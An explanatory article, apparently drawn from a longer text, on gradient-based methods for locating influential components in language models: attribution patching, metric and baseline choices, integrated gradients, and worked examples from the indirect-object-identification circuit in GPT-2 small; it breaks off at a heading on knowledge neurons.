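# Gradient-based sensitivity for locating influential components in language models

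## What a gradient at an internal point measures

Gradient-based sensitivity analysis is a family of methods for finding the internal parts of a language model that matter for a given output. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next through a long series of arithmetic steps. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Nearly all of these steps have derivatives, so we can calculate the rate at which the output would change if one activation were slightly different. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use these rates to decide which parts of a model to examine more closely.

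The main attraction of gradients is that they take far less computation than testing each component separately. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, as having 48 layers and internal vectors of 1,600 numbers. The model has 1,200 attention heads and 307,200 neurons, each with its own output at every position in the text. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore gives more than 30 million places to test. Testing them separately takes one run of the model per test, while a single backward pass computes the derivatives for all of them.

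### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a vector, which each layer then adds to. This running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to.

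Each layer makes two additions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write them as follows, leaving out the normalisation steps that rescale the vector:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The attention block consists of heads that work in parallel. A head compares the vector at the current position with itself and with the vectors at earlier positions, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add a mix of information from all these positions to the current one. A position never receives information from later ones, so a change at one token can affect only that position and the ones after it.

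The MLP (multilayer perceptron) contains the neurons and processes each position separately. In the standard design, a neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and applies a nonlinear function to get a single number, its activation. It then adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the stream. The nonlinear functions in heads and neurons are one reason the output does not change in proportion to internal changes.

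After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts the residual stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. To take a derivative, a researcher has to reduce the logits to a single number, the metric M. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", M might be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".

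### Gradient and first-order estimate

For a function of one number, the derivative is the slope of its graph. An activation is usually a vector, so the metric has one slope for each entry, and the list of these slopes is the gradient, ∇M. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) defines the gradient at an internal point by replacing the residual stream at one layer and one token position with a variable vector u and running the rest of the model normally. The final result, in that paper the log-probability of an answer, is then a function of u. The gradient is the derivative of this function at the value the model actually computed.

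Under this definition, the prompt, the weights and all earlier activations stay fixed, while all later activations are recomputed. The gradient therefore includes every route from the chosen point to the output, including those through later heads and neurons. If a head in layer 7 affects the answer only through a head in layer 8, the gradients at both heads include the same effect. Estimated effects can therefore be summed across heads in the same layer but not across heads in different layers, as Nanda points out.

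The gradient turns into a prediction through the first-order approximation. Let a be the activation and δ a change to it. Then

M(a + δ) ≈ M(a) + ∇M·δ

The dot product ∇M·δ multiplies each entry of the change δ by the matching slope and adds the results. A large change in a direction where the slopes are zero contributes nothing to the prediction. The formula leaves out a remainder that Zhang and colleagues state is on the order of the squared length of δ, so halving a small step cuts the error to about a quarter.

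A toy response with one activation makes this concrete:

M(a) = 3a − a²

The metric's slope at any point is 3 − 2a, so at a = 0 the slope is 3. For a step of 0.1, the formula predicts an increase of 0.30, and the true increase is 0.29. For a step of 1, it predicts an increase of 3, but the true increase is only 2. The error is exactly the square of the step, δ², which is a negligible 0.01 for the small step but 1 for the large step, half of the true effect. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook on neural networks, works through a similar parabola, x² − 1.5x. Starting from x = 0.5, a step of 0.01 gives a true value of −0.5049 and a predicted value of −0.5050.

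The slope also depends on the starting point. In the toy response, it is 3 at a = 0 and 1 at a = 1. A gradient therefore describes a component on a particular input, and the same attention head can have a steep slope on one prompt and a shallow one on another. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, observe that the directions to which the output is most sensitive vary with the context in four language models.

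### From gradient to Jacobian

Sometimes the quantity of interest is a vector, such as the full set of logits or the residual stream several layers later. The derivative is then a matrix called the Jacobian, with one row for each number in the later vector and one column for each number in the earlier one. Each entry is the rate at which one later number changes with one earlier number. If the quantity of interest is a single number, the matrix has one row, which is the gradient.

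Shafran and Geva use the Jacobian J from an activation to the logits. A small step v in the activation shifts the logits by approximately Jv. Multiplying Jv by the softmax Jacobian gives the approximate shift in the probabilities. This follows from the chain rule for vectors, which says that the Jacobian of several operations in sequence is the product of their separate Jacobians.

In a model with a residual stream, each block computes x + h(x), so its factor in this product is the Jacobian I + ∂h/∂x, where I is the identity matrix. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that this identity term helps to keep gradients from vanishing in deep networks. Because I leaves a vector unchanged, a change to the residual stream passes straight on to the next layer, with the block's own response added to it. If a change adds 1 in some direction and the next block responds by writing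 −0.4 in the same direction, a change of 0.6 travels onward.

### Why one backward pass is enough

A forward pass runs the model from tokens to logits. A backward pass starts at the metric and works towards the input, and a small example from *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of methods for computing derivatives, shows how. Take

y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂)

at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. The forward pass computes and stores the logarithm (0.693), the product (10) and the sine (−0.959), which combine to 11.652.

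The backward pass begins at y. The output rises one for one with the logarithm and the product and falls one for one with the sine, so the derivatives of y with respect to these three intermediate values are 1, 1 and −1. The input x₂ affects y through both the product and the sine. The product contributes 2, the value of x₁, to the derivative, and the sine contributes −cos(5), or about −0.284, for a total of about 1.716. The same procedure gives 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 for x₁. To reach the inputs, the pass had to compute the derivative of y with respect to every intermediate value.

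In a transformer, those intermediate values are the activations. The backward pass moves from the metric M towards the input, multiplying a vector by the Jacobian of each operation on the way. At each point, that vector is the gradient of M with respect to the activation there. Training uses these gradients to compute the gradients for the weights, which show how to adjust them. Interpretability researchers keep the activation gradients and leave the weights unchanged.

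The saving depends on M being a single number, because a full Jacobian needs one backward pass for each output. For the logits, that means one for each token in the vocabulary. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, computing a gradient with a backward pass takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two to three times as much. The backward pass also takes a lot of memory, because it needs the values that the forward pass produced. Software can reduce this by storing only some of those values and recomputing the rest, which takes extra computation.

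### Three questions about an internal point

A researcher might want to know at least three things about an internal point: whether a given piece of information is present there, whether a small change there would change the output, and whether the point drives the model's behaviour on a particular input.

The answers can differ, even in the toy response M = 3a − a². Suppose the model has a second activation, b, which equals 1 when the prompt is in French and 0 otherwise, and the formula for M stays the same. Then b encodes whether the prompt is in French, but changing b has no effect on the metric. Now suppose a = 1.5 on some input. The gradient with respect to a is 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 0, so a small change in a barely affects the metric. But a still drives the metric on this input, because setting a to 0 would lower M from 2.25 to 0.

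A gradient measures how a small change at an internal point would affect a chosen metric. Activations do not depend on this choice, so a single run has one set of activations but a separate set of gradients for each metric. Drechsel and Herbold (2026) illustrate this with gender in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*. When a model is about to predict a pronoun, its activations just before the pronoun are the same whether the researcher has "she" or "he" in mind. The gradients differ because the metric depends on the candidate word.

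A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from a model's activations. The researcher runs the model on labelled prompts, saves the activation at a chosen layer and position, and fits the probe while keeping the model's weights fixed. High accuracy on new prompts means that the property is decodable at that point, and repeating the procedure at each layer shows where it is easiest to decode. The calculation does not use the model's output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) accordingly distinguishes between information that someone could decode from a representation and information that later computation uses. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports, for example, that a direction in Google's Gemma tracked a decodable property but did not reliably control the model's choices.

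Activation patching tests which components drive a behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with two prompts that differ only in the landmark, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt (the source run) and saves its activations. During a second run on the Colosseum prompt (the base run), the researcher replaces one component's activation with the saved value and records how far the metric, M, moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". If the answer flips, the saved activation was sufficient to carry the landmark's identity in this context. Because the prompts share their language and sentence structure, the test isolates the parts of the model that process the landmark. Setting the activation to zero instead, known as ablation, would disrupt everything the activation carries.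 Attribution patching estimates the effect of the swap without performing it, as ∇M·δ, where the patch shift δ is the source-run activation minus the base-run activation.

Researchers ask these questions about units supplied by sparse autoencoders. A single neuron is often hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, then reconstructs the vector from that list. According to Zhang and colleagues, the list is typically 16 to 128 times as long as the vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large entries, so most entries are zero on any given input. Each entry gives the strength of one feature, which is a direction in activation space, on that input.

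The active features show what information is present, often in terms a person can name. A researcher can also patch a feature by swapping in its strength from the source run. The slope of the metric with respect to a feature's strength is ∇M·f, where f is the feature's direction, so the same backward pass also gives the slopes for features. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranks the same features in two ways, by their weight in a probe and by the sensitivity of the model's True/False answer to them.

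## Choosing the output number, the internal units and the comparison prompt

Before computing a gradient, a researcher chooses a metric, the internal units to score, and the comparison activations. These choices determine what the scores mean. Different choices can rank different heads highest for the same model and task.

### A running example

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The expected next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. "John", the subject, appears twice, and the two occurrences are usually called S1 and S2.

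Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the mean difference was 3.56. Its mean probability for the correct name was only 49%, since other words can also follow "gave a drink to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model.

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Duplicate-token heads signal at S2 that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads pass this on and turn the attention of later heads away from "John". These later heads, called name movers, copy the name they attend to into the output. Two negative name movers instead lower the logit of the name they attend to.

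The rest of the discussion uses this set-up:

- **Base run:** "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: "Mary")
- **Source run:** "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (answer: "John")
- **Metric:** M = logit("Mary") − logit("John") at the last position

The source sentence is also a normal IOI sentence, but with the roles reversed, so M is typically around +3.6 in the base run and −3.6 in the source run. The two sentences are identical up to S2, so all activations before S2 are the same in both runs. The patch shift δ is therefore zero at those positions, and so is any score of the form ∇M·δ, however large the gradient.

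### The metric

The backward pass starts from the slope of the metric with respect to each logit. Writing p for the model's probabilities in the base run, these starting slopes are:

| Metric | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit of another token k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Log-probability of "Mary" | 1 − p(Mary) | −p(John) | −p(k) |
| Loss (negative log-probability of "Mary") | p(Mary) − 1 | p(John) | p(k) |
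| Probability of "Mary" | p(Mary)(1 − p(Mary)) | −p(Mary)p(John) | −p(Mary)p(k) |
| KL divergence from the base run's own output | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The logit difference is linear in the logits, so any curvature in the response comes from the network. It is also unaffected by a head that raises the logits of all names equally, which helps the model produce a name but not choose between the two. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this metric most when several disagree, but they warn that the difference can rise because "John" became less likely, without "Mary" becoming more likely. If the base run favours the wrong answer, a change that damages the model indiscriminately can also look like an improvement. Checking the two logits separately exposes both cases.

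The log-probability doesn't require a wrong answer for comparison, but it mixes the choice between names with everything else that could come next. Suppose p(Mary) is 0.49 and p(John) is 0.014, and some head raises both logits by 1. The logit difference stays the same, while the log-probability of "Mary" rises by 0.38. The slopes in the table would predict a rise of 0.50, because the metric itself is nonlinear in the logits. The log-probability also saturates. At p(Mary) = 0.99, the slope for the "Mary" logit is only 0.01, so a head that makes the model still more confident barely changes the metric.

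Loss is the same quantity with the sign reversed, so a positive effect means a worse prediction. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) used loss in AtP* to test attribution patching on the Pythia family of open models. They acknowledged that the logit difference might suit a gradient method better because it is linear in the logits. But they objected that it depends on the chosen wrong answer, which may not be meaningful when a sentence has several plausible completions.

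Probability is a poorer choice. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy does not work with gradients because it changes only when the top answer changes, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

A metric can also be a value inside the model. For instance, a researcher can differentiate a name mover head's attention to "Mary" to find what controls that head.

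### Why KL divergence can give zero everywhere

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole probability distributions. If P is the output of the base run and Q the output after some internal change,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) ln(P(k)/Q(k)),

where the sum runs over all tokens k. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. This makes it attractive for judging whether a change has disturbed the model in any way, including ways that a comparison of two names would miss.

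The slope of D with respect to the logit of token k is Q(k) − P(k). At the base run nothing has changed, so Q equals P and every slope is zero. The backward pass multiplies this vector of zeros by Jacobians, so the gradient is zero at every head, neuron and feature, and so is every estimate ∇M·δ. Syed, Rager and Conmy avoided KL divergence for this reason in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023).

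The real effects are not zero. With a vocabulary of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, raising the second token's logit by 1 gives a divergence of about 0.059, and lowering it by 1 gives about 0.035. The divergence is flat at its minimum and increases in both directions, which a straight-line estimate cannot represent.

KL divergence becomes usable when the gradient is taken at a point where the outputs differ. If the base run uses the name-swapped sentence and P comes from the original sentence, the gradients are no longer zero. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) instead uses integrated gradients, which combine gradients from several points along a path between two states. Its main analysis takes seven steps from a model without an adapter (a small set of added weights) to the same model with the adapter at full strength.

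*Beyond Patching* (2026) argues for KL divergence because researchers usually judge a finished circuit by it, and the scores should target the same quantity. That argument is strongest when the aim is to preserve the model's whole output. For the narrower question of how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" over "John", KL divergence also measures changes in the output that are unrelated to names.

### The units

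The coarsest common unit is the whole residual stream at one layer and position. Replacing it swaps everything the model has computed there so far, so a large effect shows where the relevant information is but not which component wrote it. Nanda suspected that gradient estimates would be less accurate for such large units, because a larger change may have a more nonlinear effect.

A head's output is what one head adds to the residual stream. Kramár and colleagues divided heads further into queries and keys, which set the attention weights, and values, which carry the content the head moves. This separates where a head attends from what it copies. They also kept the head's output as a unit, because a query may be identical in both prompts and so have no effect even in an important head.

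Replacing a neuron's value before its nonlinearity has the same real effect as replacing the value after it, but the gradient estimate is usually better for the value after. Sparse autoencoder features are often easier to interpret than neurons, but they leave out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) also points out that the autoencoder's own nonlinearity adds curvature.

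The unit can also be a connection between two components. Each component reads a sum of earlier outputs from the residual stream, so a researcher can change one term of that sum for one reader and leave it unchanged for all the others. Syed and colleagues estimate the effect as

δ_u · ∇_v M,

where δ_u is the patch shift in the earlier component's output and ∇_v M is the gradient at the later component's input. Scores for connections can separate two arrangements that look the same when the units are whole components. In one, head A affects the output through head B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B reads from A and adjusts the strength of the signal.

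Finer units leave more components to score. *Beyond Patching* puts the number of connections in GPT-2 small on the order of 10,000, and *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) counts more than 79,000 in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse units and moving to finer ones where those show an effect.

Results for one kind of unit may not hold for another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested circuits made of selected connections in five Pythia models. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when the test kept every outgoing connection of the components involved instead of only the selected ones. A test that keeps whole components can therefore make a list of connections look much more complete than it is.

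### The comparison

A patching score depends on the difference between two activations, so it can only reveal components that respond to that difference. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways of altering an IOI sentence. Applied to the running example, three of them are:

| Names in the source sentence | What differs from "Mary and John … John" |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The correct name and its position |
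| John and Mary … Mary | The correct name, but not its position |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | All the names, and whether any name repeats |

All three leave the grammar alone, so a head that only tracks sentence structure should score close to zero.

If the comparison prompt uses a random token or an unrelated text, the patch shift mixes differences in names, grammar and topic. Kramár and colleagues tried this with two unrelated fragments, one about a festival and one about rules and regulations, and found attribution patching only somewhat less effective at finding the units with the largest real effects. The estimates can therefore remain reasonably accurate even when the comparison doesn't isolate a specific difference.

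Another option is to replace an activation with its mean over many sentences, so that δ is the mean minus the base-run activation. This removes what varies across those sentences and keeps what they share. Every normal IOI sentence repeats a name, so a mean over such sentences would have kept the signal that a name had been repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore took their means from sentences with three unrelated names. They also averaged within each template, because the same position can hold a name in one template and a verb in another.

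Replacing an activation with zero gives δ = −a. Suppose a head writes 4 in some direction on every sentence. Replacing that value with the one from the source run or with the mean leaves it at 4, so δ is zero, whereas zeroing the head gives δ = −4. The score then includes everything the head contributes, even if that has no bearing on the choice of name. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, possibly because later components rely on the average output as a constant offset.

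The choice of base prompt also affects the scores. Suppose a later component computes C = A × B, where A and B are 1 in the original sentence and 0 in the altered one. The slope of C with respect to A is B, which is 1 if the original sentence is the base and 0 if the altered one is. So a component that works only together with another can disappear from the scores when the altered sentence is the base. If either component is enough on its own, C = A + B − AB and the slope is 1 − B, which is 0 for the original sentence and 1 for the altered one. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same asymmetry for activation patching. Computing the scores with each prompt as the base can reveal it and takes little extra compute.

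### Averaging over positions and prompts

A gradient gives a separate score for each unit, position and prompt, but researchers usually want one score per head for the whole task. Adding a head's scores across the positions in a prompt estimates the effect of replacing its output at all those positions at once.

Averaging across sentences is riskier because opposite effects can cancel. For example, a head that always raised the logit of the first name in the sentence by 2 would help in "When Mary and John … John" and hurt in "When John and Mary … John". Zeroing it would change the correct name's lead by −2 in the first sentence and +2 in the second, so the average would be zero even though the head affects both.

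Syed et al. and Kramár et al. both take absolute values before averaging, which gives this head a score of 2. Heads that always add 2 or always subtract 2 get the same score, so it can't distinguish name movers from negative name movers. Random errors also no longer cancel, so a useless head with noisy estimates gets a positive score. Reporting the plain average next to the average absolute value avoids most of this confusion, because a head that always adds 2 gets 2 and 2, while the first-name head gets 0 and 2.

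A component's score can be too high when it is the sum of the absolute scores of its connections, as *Beyond Patching* describes. Two connections with effects of +2 and −2 give a score of 4, even if replacing the whole component would change almost nothing. Pooling different kinds of prompts can also hide differences between them. Sun found that the ranking of connections in Gemma 2 2B changed with the number of digits in an addition problem.

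### How much the choices change the result

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) systematically varied the metric and the comparison prompt. They used real activation patching, so their results contain no error from gradient approximation. For IOI, they altered S2, ran the model on the altered sentence, and replaced one head's output at a time with its output on the original sentence. They averaged each head's effect over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads.

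With the name swap, the logit difference detected both negative name movers, but probability missed one of them. This is because the correct name had an average probability of 0.03 in the altered run, so no head could lower it by more than that, and the detection threshold was a drop of 0.027. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.0005 and detected neither negative head, though the logit difference still detected both.

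Zhang and Nanda also compared the name swap with adding Gaussian noise (random numbers) to the vector that represents S2 at the model's input. Noise made one early duplicate-token head appear harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps. Noise also disrupted the name-mover heads. Their attention to the correct name fell from 0.58 on normal sentences to 0.26, close to the 0.21 they gave S1 under noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state unlike any that occurred in training, and they recommend swapping in similar tokens where possible.

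Changing which words were altered in the comparison prompt had the largest effect on the IOI results. Most methods missed at least two of the three name movers when S2 was altered, but almost all methods found all three when S1 and the indirect object were altered instead. A method may therefore miss a head simply because the prompts did not differ in the information that head handles.

The study covered models of up to 6 billion parameters. Gradient estimates of the same swaps inherit these dependencies and add their own errors. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, later tested gradient-based scores directly. In one task, the model must predict a year later than one in the prompt. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, using mean activations and summed scores produced a circuit of 28 connections. Using activations from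 a matched prompt instead produced 16, and the reported overlap implies that all 16 were in the larger circuit. When they also replaced the sum with a median, the circuit had 10 connections, of which only about three were among the original 28. Each of the three circuits disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of prompts, so this error rate gives no reason to prefer one circuit over the others.

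On IOI, the circuits from the same model also overlapped little, but they disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so their low overlap is weak evidence about whether circuits that perform well would overlap.

A circuit can also fail when the comparison changes after the search. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) selected circuits for completing Python documentation, using activations from a matched prompt for the connections outside each circuit. When mean activations were used instead, the accuracy of circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B fell to 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92.

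## Scoring components by gradient size, gradient times activation and integrated gradients

A score of the form ∇M·δ needs a second set of activations to determine the patch shift δ. With only one prompt, a researcher can still score components by gradient size, gradient times activation, or integrated gradients. Zhang and colleagues cover all three in their survey.

### Three scores from one prompt

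Let a be a component's activation, with entries a₁, a₂ and so on, and let g₁, g₂ and so on be the metric's slopes with respect to them. The scores are:

- Gradient norm: ‖∇M‖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + …)
- Gradient times activation: ∇M·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + …
- Integrated gradients, for entry k: (aₖ − a′ₖ) × ∫₀¹ gₖ(a′ + t(a − a′)) dt

The gradient norm measures how much the metric could change for a small step in the activation, taken in the most effective direction. If the slopes are 3 and 4, the norm is 5, so a step of length 0.1 can change M by at most about 0.5. The calculation doesn't include the size of the activation, so a component that contributes nothing on this prompt can still have a large gradient norm.

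Gradient times activation estimates the effect of removing the component, which means setting its activation a to zero. The change is then δ = −a, and the first-order formula predicts that M falls by ∇M·a. If the gradient is (3, 4) and the activation is (2, −1), the predicted fall is 6 − 4 = 2. If the activation is (4, −3), the predicted fall is 12 − 12 = 0, although the gradient's norm is still 5.

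Integrated gradients replace the slope at one point with an integral that gives the average slope along the straight line from a′ to a. The vector a′ is a reference activation called the baseline, which is often zero and is unrelated to the base run. Multiplying the average slope for each entry by that entry's total change from a′ to a gives its share of the change in M, and the sum of these shares is the component's score.

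### Saturation and completeness

The toy response M = 3a − a² has zero slope at a = 1.5, so the gradient norm and gradient times activation are both zero there, even though setting a to 0 lowers M by 2.25. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 recover the whole effect. The slope falls linearly from 3 to 0 as a goes from 0 to 1.5, so its average is 1.5 and the score is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

A function is saturated when a small change in its input has almost no effect although a large one would. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients partly to deal with saturation. The paper's example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the slope is 0. Along the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Integrated gradients multiplies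 this average by the change in x, which gives a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full rise. Attention weights can saturate in a similar way.

Gradient times activation can also be far too large in magnitude. At a = 3, the toy response has a slope of −3, so the score is −9. But M is zero at both a = 3 and a = 0, so removing the activation changes nothing. Integrated gradients correctly give zero, because M rises by 2.25 between a = 0 and a = 1.5 and then falls by the same amount between a = 1.5 and a = 3.

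Integrated gradients get these cases right because of a property called completeness:

Σₖ IGₖ = M(a) − M(a′)

As t increases from 0 to 1, the rate at which M changes is found by multiplying each entry's slope by its total change and adding the products. Integrating this rate gives the total change in M. Sundararajan and colleagues note that the result still holds despite the kinks in functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

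Integrated gradients are unnecessary when only one number changes. By completeness, the score equals the effect of setting that number to its baseline, which one extra forward pass would measure directly. The method is more useful when many numbers change together, because the same backward passes then divide the total effect among them.

Software approximates the integral with an average over m points, called steps. If the points are evenly spaced and end at the activation, the toy example gives 2.25 × (1 − 1/m), which is 1.80 for five steps and 2.14 for 20. A single step gives zero because it is the same as gradient times activation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend checking that the scores add up to M(a) − M(a′) and adding steps if they don't.

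These steps reduce the computational saving that makes gradients attractive. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of methods for finding circuits, covers versions of integrated gradients that score connections. The computation required is proportional to the number of steps if the path runs between two inputs, and to the number of steps times the number of layers if each layer's activations have their own path.

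### The baseline and the path

Completeness guarantees the total for a given baseline but gives no basis for choosing one. In the toy response at a = 1.5, a baseline of 0 gives a score of 2.25, while a baseline of 1 gives 0.25. Both are correct because they measure changes from different starting points.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero. For text they use zero vectors as the model's input, though they acknowledge that no real text produces such an input. Inside the model, zero is a reasonable baseline for a neuron whose activation is near zero when it is off, but less suitable for a head that writes the same large vector on every prompt. Gradient times activation always uses a zero baseline.

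The path matters when activations interact, as in the earlier examples A × B, where both are needed, and A + B − AB, where either is enough. The table uses each expression as the metric M, with A and B both equal to 1.

| Response | Gradient times activation (A, B) | Integrated gradients from zero (A, B) | Fall in M from zeroing A alone | Fall in M from zeroing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A × B | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
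| A + B − AB | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Integrated gradients divides the joint effect equally between A and B in both cases, so you cannot tell from the scores whether removing A alone would matter. Gradient times activation gives the effect of removing A alone exactly, because M is linear in A when B is fixed. But its scores add up to 2 for the product and 0 for the other response, although the joint effect is 1 in both. A group of redundant components can therefore be important even when gradient times activation gives its members low scores.

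The equal split comes from moving A and B together. If the path raises A first and B second, the product stays at zero until B moves, and B gets all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to inputs with identical roles and values. The Shapley value from game theory, which averages over every order in which the inputs could change, also gives such inputs equal credit, but its scores can differ from those of the straight line.

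For the function min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, integrating gradients along a straight line gives all the credit to x₁, while averaging over the orders in which the inputs are changed gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proofs favouring integrated gradients assume a particular class of methods and a particular path from the start. The proofs therefore do not show that a straight line through activation space passes only through states the model could reach.

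### Why raw gradient norms are not comparable

An attention head multiplies its input by a value matrix and, later, by an output matrix. Suppose someone multiplies every value weight by 10 and divides every output weight by 10. The model's outputs stay exactly the same, but the head's value vectors become ten times as long and the gradients at them become a tenth as large. In general, if b = c × a, then

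∂M/∂b = (1/c) × ∂M/∂a

A ranking of heads by gradient norm can therefore change even when the model's behaviour does not. Gradient times activation is unaffected because the two factors of 10 cancel, as they do in integrated gradients from a zero baseline.

Normalisation layers cause a similar effect in ordinary models. They divide the residual stream by a measure of its size before it enters a block. Doubling the stream's norm therefore leaves the block's input unchanged, but halves the effect that a change of fixed size in the stream has on that input. The stream's norm can differ greatly between layers, so equal gradient norms at two layers need not mean equal sensitivity to a change of, say, 1% of the stream's norm.

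Normalisation can also make the other two scores fail. Just before the final normalisation, multiplying the whole residual stream by a positive number leaves the logits unchanged, ignoring the tiny constant that software adds to avoid dividing by zero. The slope along the stream's own direction is therefore zero, so ∇M·a is zero on every prompt and for every metric computed from those logits, even though the stream at this point carries everything the model is about to use. With integrated gradients from zero, nearly all the change occurs in a tiny interval next to zero. Twenty evenly spaced steps would miss it, though the completeness check would reveal the error.

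Gradients for weights depend on scale too. Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, compared the squared gradient norm, or gradient energy, of the weights in different parts of Pythia and OLMo models. It peaked at the unembedding, where it was up to 27.8 times the average for a transformer layer in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. At each position, the gradient energy of the unembedding is

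‖r‖² × ‖h‖²

where h is the final activation vector and r is the prediction error: the model's probabilities, minus 1 for the correct token. If the final normalisation made h twice as long and the unembedding weights were half as large, the logits would stay the same. The energy of the weight gradient would be four times as large, while the squared norm of the gradient at h would fall to a quarter.

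Ran and colleagues use the peak to find training examples that influenced an output, because it lets them store gradients for only one part of the model. Their results support that use, but the peak is not evidence that the unembedding contributes most to a behaviour. Gradient norms are safer to compare between units of the same kind in the same layer, or after multiplying each gradient by how much its activation typically varies.

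### Origins in pruning

Gradient scores for internal units go back to research on pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller. Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* (1989) proposed measuring each unit's relevance, both to trim networks and to understand them. Relevance is the error without the unit minus the error with it (Reed and Marks, *Neural Smithing*, 1999). To avoid testing each unit separately, Mozer and Smolensky multiplied its activity by a gate α, equal to 1 in normal operation and 0 when the unit is absent, and used the derivative of the error with respect to α. By the chain rule, this derivative at α = 1 is the unit's activity times the gradient of the error with respect to that activity, which is gradient times activation.

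Optimal Brain Damage, which Yann LeCun and colleagues published soon afterwards, estimates how much the error increases when individual weights are removed. At the end of training, the slope of the error with respect to each weight is close to zero, so a first-order estimate is uninformative. The method therefore uses second derivatives, which measure how quickly the error rises as a weight moves away from its trained value.

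Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, applied the gate to attention heads. They averaged the absolute value of gradient times activation over many examples, using the loss as the metric. They then removed heads, lowest-scoring first, from an English-to-French translation model and from BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words. They could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT without a noticeable drop in performance, but removing more caused a sharp decline.

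The gradient ranking also worked better than a ranking by the measured effect of removing each head alone, possibly because those effects were measured with accuracy or a translation score, which can miss small shifts in probability that change the loss. In the translation model's encoder, only 8 of 96 heads had a statistically significant effect when removed alone, and four of those removals improved the score.

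Michel and colleagues divided the scores in each layer by their combined norm. This corrects for differences in scale between layers, but it also gives every layer the same total weight, so the best head in an unimportant layer can rank as high as the best head in an important one.

### Knowledge neurons

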